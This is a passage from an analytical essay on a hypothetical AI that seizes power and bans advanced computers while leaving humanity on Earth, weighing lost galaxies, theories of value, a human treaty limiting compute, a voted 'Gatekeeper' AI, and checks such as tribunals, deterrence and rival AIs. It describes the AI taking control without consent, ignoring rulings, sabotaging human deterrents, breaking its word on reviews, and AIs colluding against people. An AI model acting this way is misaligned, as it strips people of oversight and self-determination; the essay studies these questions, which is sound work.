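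The two limits differ most in how easily the AI could reverse them. It could lift a ban on computers at any time, but it couldn't give back a star whose energy it had already used. The expansion of the universe also carries galaxies permanently out of reach, about one for every few years of delay, according to Nesov. At one every three years, humanity would lose about 330 galaxies during a thousand-year ban, less than a ten-millionth of those it could reach now. Even a very long ban would therefore take away only a tiny share of the galaxies within reach, as long as the ban eventually ended and the AI didn't expand in the meantime.

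### How small is the share?

Citing a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, Nesov says that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If each has roughly 100 billion stars, then one star's share of the total is

1 ÷ (4 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹) = 2.5 × 10⁻²¹

Keeping only the Sun's light out of all the available starlight would be like keeping about three litres of water out of all the world's oceans. People confined to Earth would have even less, because Earth catches only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. Their share of the available starlight would be about 10⁻³⁰.

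The number of galaxies and the number of stars in a typical galaxy are both uncertain, but better estimates would hardly change the conclusion. If other civilisations had already claimed 99.9% of the reachable universe, one star would still be only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of what remained. The bigger uncertainty is whether people would have reached any of it without the ruling AI. They might have destroyed themselves or decided to stay at home. But even if they had only a 1% chance of settling the reachable universe, the AI would have taken an expected 4 × 10¹⁸ stars from them.

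### How long could people last on Earth?

Earth will probably become uninhabitable long before the Sun dies. The Sun grows roughly 1% brighter every hundred million years, which will eventually overheat the planet. In 2021, Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard estimated that Earth's air would stay rich in oxygen for about another 1.08 billion years. Many plants could die sooner, because the warming will draw carbon dioxide out of the air. A billion years is therefore a reasonable round estimate of how long Earth will stay habitable, though people may have less time because they need crops.

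People would have to survive many natural disasters to last that long. A timeline of Earth's future on Slashdot includes at least one impact large enough to cause a mass extinction in the next 400 million years or so. Ord estimates the total risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would last a million years on average, and its chance of surviving a billion years would be practically zero. In *The Precipice*, his examples of existential catastrophe include a world that renounces further technological progress, since natural risks would eventually destroy it.

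But the ban stops only one kind of progress, and people might avert many of these disasters without advanced chips. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Spacecraft often use computers many years behind the latest ones because their chips have to withstand radiation. People under the ban could therefore probably still change an asteroid's orbit. Large volcanic eruptions would be harder to prevent, though stored food would help people survive one.

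Humanity might also be able to survive the brightening of the Sun. In 2001, three astronomers proposed moving Earth slowly outwards by steering a large asteroid or comet past it every few thousand years. The scheme would need careful navigation for hundreds of millions of years, and a single mistake could kill everyone, but people would have a very long time to practise.

Leaving might be harder. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that a vast future is practically infeasible without AI or technologies that depend on it. This seems plausible for a civilisation spanning many galaxies, but too strong as a claim about leaving at all. *Voyager 1* launched in 1977 with very weak computers and is now in interstellar space. At its speed, travelling as far as the nearest star would take about 75,000 years, so people would have to keep a crew alive for that long or build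 a much faster ship. A society with hundreds of millions of years to work on this might succeed, if the AI let the ship leave.

The AI could solve most of these problems if it chose to help. Deflecting an asteroid every few million years, for example, would take almost none of its resources. But in the base case it only enforces the ban, so people would have to solve these problems themselves.

### How bad is the loss?

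People who agree on how many stars humanity has lost could still disagree about how much the loss matters. Suppose every star could support ten billion people living good lives, and Earth supports the same number under the ban. The table shows what share of the possible value people would keep at any one time, depending on how value grows with population.

| How value grows | Share of the possible value that people keep |
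|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of people | One part in 4 × 10²⁰ |
| By the same amount with every tenfold increase in people | About a third |
| Not at all beyond ten billion people | All of it |

If value grows in proportion to resources, the ban takes away almost all of the future's value. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun*, which discusses whether a future civilisation should take the Sun apart for energy and matter, finds it horrifying to leave the Sun alone because this would waste far more than anyone has ever wasted. By the same reasoning, someone in an online discussion of AI takeover said that if people survived only until the Sun failed, the loss of value would be essentially the same as if they had died out.

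An obvious reply is that this ignores billions of years of human life. Even with only a billion years left on Earth, about 10¹⁷ more people could be born if births continued at 100 million a year, nearly a million times as many as have ever lived. It seems strange to treat their lives as practically nothing because far more people might have lived otherwise.

Both sides can accept the same arithmetic. They disagree about whether to compare a future with extinction or with the best possible future. But anyone who thinks value grows in strict proportion to resources also has to accept some alarming gambles. Suppose people under the ban could try to overthrow the AI, with a one-in-a-million chance of winning the whole reachable universe and certain extinction if they failed. The attempt would gain 4 × 10¹⁴ stars on average, so on this view they ought to make it. Most people would surely refuse,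 and many would take that as evidence against strict proportionality.

The case for proportionality also depends on how long humanity would have survived without the ban. According to a summary of David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, humanity's expected future is short if the risk of extinction is high in every century. If *r* is the risk per century, humanity lasts on average (1 − *r*)/*r* full centuries. The invented risks used earlier were 20% a century without the ruling AI and 5% with it, which give averages of four and 19 full centuries. On those numbers, the AI would have replaced humanity's short future with a longer one.

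The answer reverses if the danger is temporary. If people faced a 20% risk per century for five centuries and then none, because they had spread across many stars, they would have about a 33% chance of reaching safety. On a strictly proportional view, a one-third chance of 4 × 10²⁰ stars is worth vastly more than 19 centuries on one planet. Much therefore depends on whether spreading out would make a civilisation safe, and nobody has experience of that.

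The ban is much less of a disaster if value levels off as the number of people living well grows. The second ten billion happy people might add a lot, but it is less clear that the thousandth galaxy would add much to the first 999. One participant in an online discussion said it would be no tragedy if 90% of the galaxy went to alien purposes and people flourished in the other 10%. Someone who thinks value levels off once one planet is full of people living well might accept an even smaller share. The main losses under the ban would then be practical ones, such as missing medicines, and the risk that a natural disaster would end human history early.

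Some people care about the welfare of those who will exist but see no value in ensuring that more people exist. In the *Discussion Thread* (2025) of the same extinction debate, the contributor MichaelStJules wrote that he didn't think it valuable to ensure that future beings exist for their own sake. On this view, leaving the galaxy empty harms no one. Extinction would still be terrible for the billions of people it killed, so the base case would be much better.

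He still gives great weight to beings who will exist, because there could be an astronomical number of them. People born under the ban in ten thousand years might suffer from diseases that better computers could have cured. But the ban would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so those people would never have been born without it. A strict believer in this view might conclude that the ban hadn't harmed them as long as their lives were worth living, a conclusion many philosophers find hard to accept.

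But the ban could take a great deal from people who are already alive. If advanced AI could have kept someone healthy for 10,000 years and she dies at 85 because of the ban, she has lost more than 99% of the life she could have had. The farmer might care more about a longer life than about any number of galaxies. Nesov thinks the main reason left for building powerful AI quickly is to give people alive today better health and longer lives, and says that critics of waiting seldom discuss how to weigh this against the whole human future.

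On all these views, the loss depends on how well lives go or how many there are. Someone could instead value *self-determination*, people's ability to decide for themselves what humanity will become, for its own sake. Suppose humanity would have voted to stay on Earth with 1990s computers forever. The ban would then not deprive people of any stars or cures they would otherwise have had, but it would still take away their decision and later generations' chance to reverse it. By this standard, a splendid civilisation built elsewhere by the AI doesn't reduce the loss. Nesov's comfortable future still falls short, because people would have had no say in how small their share was.

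## Could people live under the same ban and still be in control?

People could have the same computers as in the base case without an AI ruling them. Suppose the world's governments had agreed to stop at 1990s computers and sent police to close any chip factory. The farmer would get the same late storm warnings and wait just as long for new medicines. But the minister who wanted a chip factory could campaign against the rule and change it if he persuaded enough people. This comparison changes only who imposes the limit, which helps separate the harm of lacking better computers from the harm of having a ruler.

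### A limit that governments set

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, has published a detailed plan for a limit of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium that would last until experts and policymakers were confident that such systems would be safe.

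The 2025 draft measures training in *floating-point operations*, which are single steps of arithmetic. Anyone could train a model using fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the training in writing. Above 10²⁴, the treaty would forbid training, except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, took about three times that upper limit to train.

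Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. People could still run existing AI models, so the draft is much looser than the ban in the base case. But a coalition could adopt that stricter ban through the same institutions.

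The draft also restricts research. As training methods improve, a treaty that covered only large clusters would eventually have to extend to home computers. To avoid that, Scher and colleagues would rather stop people from discovering better methods. Member countries would have to prevent anyone from publishing or teaching prohibited research, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they worked.

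The treaty has no end date, but people could change it. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could amend it if all its members agreed. All the member countries would meet every three years to review how it was working. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could adjust the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The restrictions might end once researchers had spent years solving problems of *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agreed that the methods worked.

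Many people inside AI companies have asked for something milder than a ban. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison 2026), which would allow a slowdown if one became necessary.

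### Would enforcing the limit be oppressive?

A human-made ban could be worse to live under than the ruling AI's. In Tegmark's *1984* scenario, a surveillance state enforces such a ban. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers their own plan would give them to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers. They suggest in a footnote that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

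Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict the publication of nuclear research and carry out extensive surveillance. Keeping new legal powers narrow and being open about their use could limit abuse.

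This may be a good reason to accept the treaty, but enforcement could still be harsh. At first, few people would be monitored closely, because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and governments might have to watch more of them if better methods kept appearing despite the ban. Human enforcers would therefore face the same pressure to widen the ban as the ruling AI would. People under a treaty could decide that the surveillance was no longer worth it and accept more risk instead.

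Not everyone would have an equal say in that decision. About four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China, in countries that could recommend amendments but could not pass or block them. Because the Council acts by consensus, either of its first two members could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites, or a finding that it had used force improperly. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice (the NPT requires three months) and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, other countries could still attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

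So a ban that humans impose can still involve domination in Pettit's sense, with strong countries dominating weak ones. It does not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because humans make the decision, even if most of them are in Washington and Beijing. That test is so easy to pass that even the rulers in *1984* would pass it. But under a human ban, weaker countries could find allies, withhold trade or exploit disagreements between the two powers, and none of this would work against the ruling AI.

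A ban that people can repeal also takes away fewer of their options. The empowerment measure can count the histories a society is able to choose, and these still include histories with advanced computing as long as the society can decide to return to it. People would lose time and medicines while the ban lasted, but the gap would not have to widen forever.

### Building a Gatekeeper on purpose

Governments break treaties, so people might prefer an enforcer that nobody can bribe or intimidate. Suppose humanity held a referendum on building a Gatekeeper, the AI in Tegmark's scenario that exists only to prevent another superintelligence. Seventy percent of voters approve, and engineers switch on a system that has the same power as the ruling AI and enforces the same ban. Daily life would be the same as in the base case, but people would have chosen it.

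Bales writes that even if humans died out, AI systems might carry out a plan humans had left behind, and that humanity would then, in a sense, be directing civilisation. If so, living people whose Gatekeeper follows their plan are surely directing it in that sense too.

The builders would have to get the Gatekeeper's goal right the first time, because a mistake might be permanent, whereas governments could correct a treaty at their next conference. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably give an AI a particular goal with current methods. If engineers did learn to build such a system safely, they would have solved much of the problem that made a ban attractive, and people might reasonably ask the system to cure diseases as well as enforce the ban.

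A Gatekeeper that worked as intended would come closer than the ruling AI to the kind of dominating power that Luck could accept, because its builders would have chosen its goal for people's benefit. People would also know why it didn't interfere in anything else. They would have better reason to expect its restraint to last, though they could do nothing if it didn't.

### Can one generation bind the next?

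Everyone who voted in the referendum would eventually die, but the Gatekeeper would go on enforcing the ban. Thomas Jefferson considered a similar problem in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer would be an act of force and not of right.

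People now live longer, so a majority lasts longer too. Suppose everyone votes from 18 and dies at 80, and the number of births stays constant. After 31 years, half of all adults would have been too young to vote in the referendum or not yet born. If 70% of voters had approved, the people who voted yes would stop being a majority of adults after about 18 years, and all of them would be dead after 62.

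Madison replied that some burdens are fair to pass on to later generations, such as debts from fighting off a conquest whose evils would have lasted for generations. A Gatekeeper that prevented human extinction would be a strong example, because without it the later generations might not exist. Madison also thought that people give tacit consent to the laws they leave in place. But silence is evidence of consent only if objecting could make a difference, and the Gatekeeper would keep the ban in place even if a whole generation objected.

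Jefferson anticipated the reply that later generations could repeal a bad law. He thought the power to repeal a law was a poor substitute for an expiry date, because those who benefited from the law could find ways to block its repeal. The draft treaty has the same problem, since either the United States or China could block an amendment that everyone else wanted.

### Is giving up control for good a way of using it?

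In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The sailors refuse to release him when he begs, but this doesn't make them his masters, because they are following his plan and untie him once the ship has passed. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that others need not respect a man's sale of himself into slavery as an exercise of freedom, because it gives up all later use of that freedom.

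The Gatekeeper falls somewhere between the two. People give up one decision forever and keep the rest, so they give up much less than Mill's slave does. But they put themselves at the mercy of a system that could take everything else, and nobody will release them from the arrangement.

A generation can make an irreversible choice for its descendants without putting them under a ruler. If it hunts a species to extinction, later generations are still free to try to bring the species back if they learn enough genetics. The Gatekeeper, however, would stop anyone who tried to undo the decision it enforces. Voting to switch it on would therefore be an exercise of control, perhaps the largest in history, but it would leave the voters' grandchildren with no control over this one question.

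Engineers could try to build in a way out, such as a permanent shutdown of the Gatekeeper if two-thirds of voters asked for it in two referendums held ten years apart. This would answer much of Jefferson's complaint, as long as the Gatekeeper had no power to ignore the vote. If it merely chose to obey, Sparrow's objection to a master who holds referendums would still apply. Anyone who wanted to build a rival AI would also have a reason to rig the referendums, since two votes would be enough to remove the Gatekeeper. A higher threshold or a longer gap would make rigging harder, but it would also make the exit harder for honest voters to use.

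Nobody knows whether people would vote for a Gatekeeper. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked the public which of his twelve scenarios they preferred and posted the combined answers of the first 14,866 people online. The respondents chose to take part, and many had presumably heard of his book, so even a large majority for one scenario would not show what humanity wants. People who like a future may also be unwilling to bind their descendants to it.

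A more representative survey, described in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), suggests support for a conditional limit. Most of the 2,000 American adults surveyed nationwide did not support developing human-level AI until developers could prove it safe and controllable. A limit that ends when developers meet a standard is much closer to the draft treaty than to a Gatekeeper.

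### Putting limits on the ruling AI

An AI could also take power without asking and impose the ban, but still face some restraint on what else it did. Because the AI would need nobody's cooperation, it could end any check that didn't depend on a power outside its control.

Suppose people had a right to contest the AI's decisions, and the minister could take his case to a tribunal before the AI demolished his factory. The judges would have to see the AI's evidence, understand it and be able to overrule the AI. The AI might refuse to explain why a chip design was dangerous, since the explanation could teach people how to build a rival AI. Even if it did, human judges might be unable to tell a sound technical argument from a clever false one. And if they ruled for the minister, only the AI could carry out the ruling. The Cherokees' allies won in the Supreme Court in 1832, but the Cherokees were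 still forced off their land.

A tribunal could still do some good. An AI that wanted only to prevent rivals would gain little by destroying harmless factories, so it might accept help in finding its mistakes. If hearings saved 15 of the 20 factories it would otherwise wrongly destroy each year, people would be noticeably freer in practice. But they would have no protection when the AI's interests really conflicted with theirs, which is when they would need it most.

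**A human deterrent.** The weapons that Bales thinks might deter a selfish AI from taking Earth would have to give people a *second-strike capability*, meaning that enough of them would survive a surprise attack to do terrible damage, as nuclear-armed submarines could today. Let *G* be what the AI would gain by seizing Earth, *L* what it would lose if people retaliated successfully, and *p* the chance that they would succeed. Attacking is then a bad bet for the AI if

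*p* × *L* > *G*

An AI that already had most of the galaxy would gain little from Earth, so even an unreliable threat could deter it. If people could destroy something worth a thousand times as much to the AI as Earth was, any chance of success above 0.1% would be enough to deter it. But people with old computers would struggle to reach anything so valuable. The AI could also spend decades finding the submarines and sabotaging the missiles before it attacked, until the chance of success was practically zero.

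Bales adds that people fighting an AI would use whatever AI systems they still controlled, and that these might narrow the gap even if they were weaker. The ban takes those systems away. The ruling AI would also have the same reason to ban any weapon that could seriously hurt it as it has to ban advanced chips, so people would probably have to acquire the deterrent before the AI was strong enough to stop them.

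A working deterrent would protect some things better than others. People could credibly threaten to retaliate if the AI began killing them, but they would hardly risk human extinction in a war over the minister's chip factory. So the farmer could be fairly secure on her land while the ban stayed in place.

In a note, Bales imagines a group of AI systems that set up institutions to limit what any member can do to people. They might do this if some of them cared about human flourishing and wanted safeguards against the others. People would then have a party strong enough to stop the AI that threatened them, which they lack in the base case.

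Suppose three equally strong AI systems each have a 10% chance per century of turning against people, and any two can overpower the third. If those chances are independent, the risk that at least two turn in the same century is about 2.8%, compared with 10% under a single AI. But if developers trained all three in similar ways, one flaw might affect them all, and the risk could stay close to 10%.

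The three would also have to remain separate and roughly equal. One might grow faster than the others and then ignore them, or they might agree to divide Earth among themselves. Bales notes that AI systems might have better ways of cooperating with each other than with humans, and that humans might have nothing to offer an alliance. Unlike the jogger's neighbours in Lovett and Pettit's example, AI systems could agree on a plan in seconds, so they might dominate people as a group even if none could alone.

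This check also has to exist before any one AI gains the decisive strategic advantage that the base case assumes. An AI with equals does not have that advantage, and once it has gained it, it will use the ban to keep new equals from appearing.

The ban could lapse every thirty years unless people voted to renew it. Each generation would then make its own decision, as Jefferson wanted. The ban would also end by default, so the AI would have to break its word to keep it against people's wishes. But the AI could easily do that, and people would have no way to punish it.

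The AI might be more willing to keep to a review that took account of its own safety. It could promise to lift the ban once it was so far ahead that nothing people built could threaten it. But people would have trouble checking whether it had reached that point, and an AI that stood to lose a galaxy might never consider the remaining risk small enough.

### The arrangements compared

The table assumes that every arrangement bans the same computers.

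| Arrangement | Did people consent? | Can people end the ban? | Can people contest decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with the draft's institutions | Governments did, some perhaps under pressure | Yes, if the United States and China both agree | Yes, but those two countries are the judges |
| Human surveillance state, as in *1984* | Not necessarily | Only by changing or overthrowing the government | Not safely |
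| Gatekeeper, for the generation that built it | Yes, by majority vote | No, unless it has an exit that it cannot block | No |
| Gatekeeper, for later generations | No | No, unless it has an exit that it cannot block | No |
| Ruling AI with a tribunal | No | No | Yes, while the AI obeys the rulings |
| Ruling AI facing a human deterrent | No | Probably not | Only by threatening war |
| Ruling AI restrained by other AI systems | No | Only if the other systems insist | Only through the other systems |
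| Ruling AI with a dated review | No | Yes, if the AI honours the vote | Only at each review |
| Base case | No | No | No |
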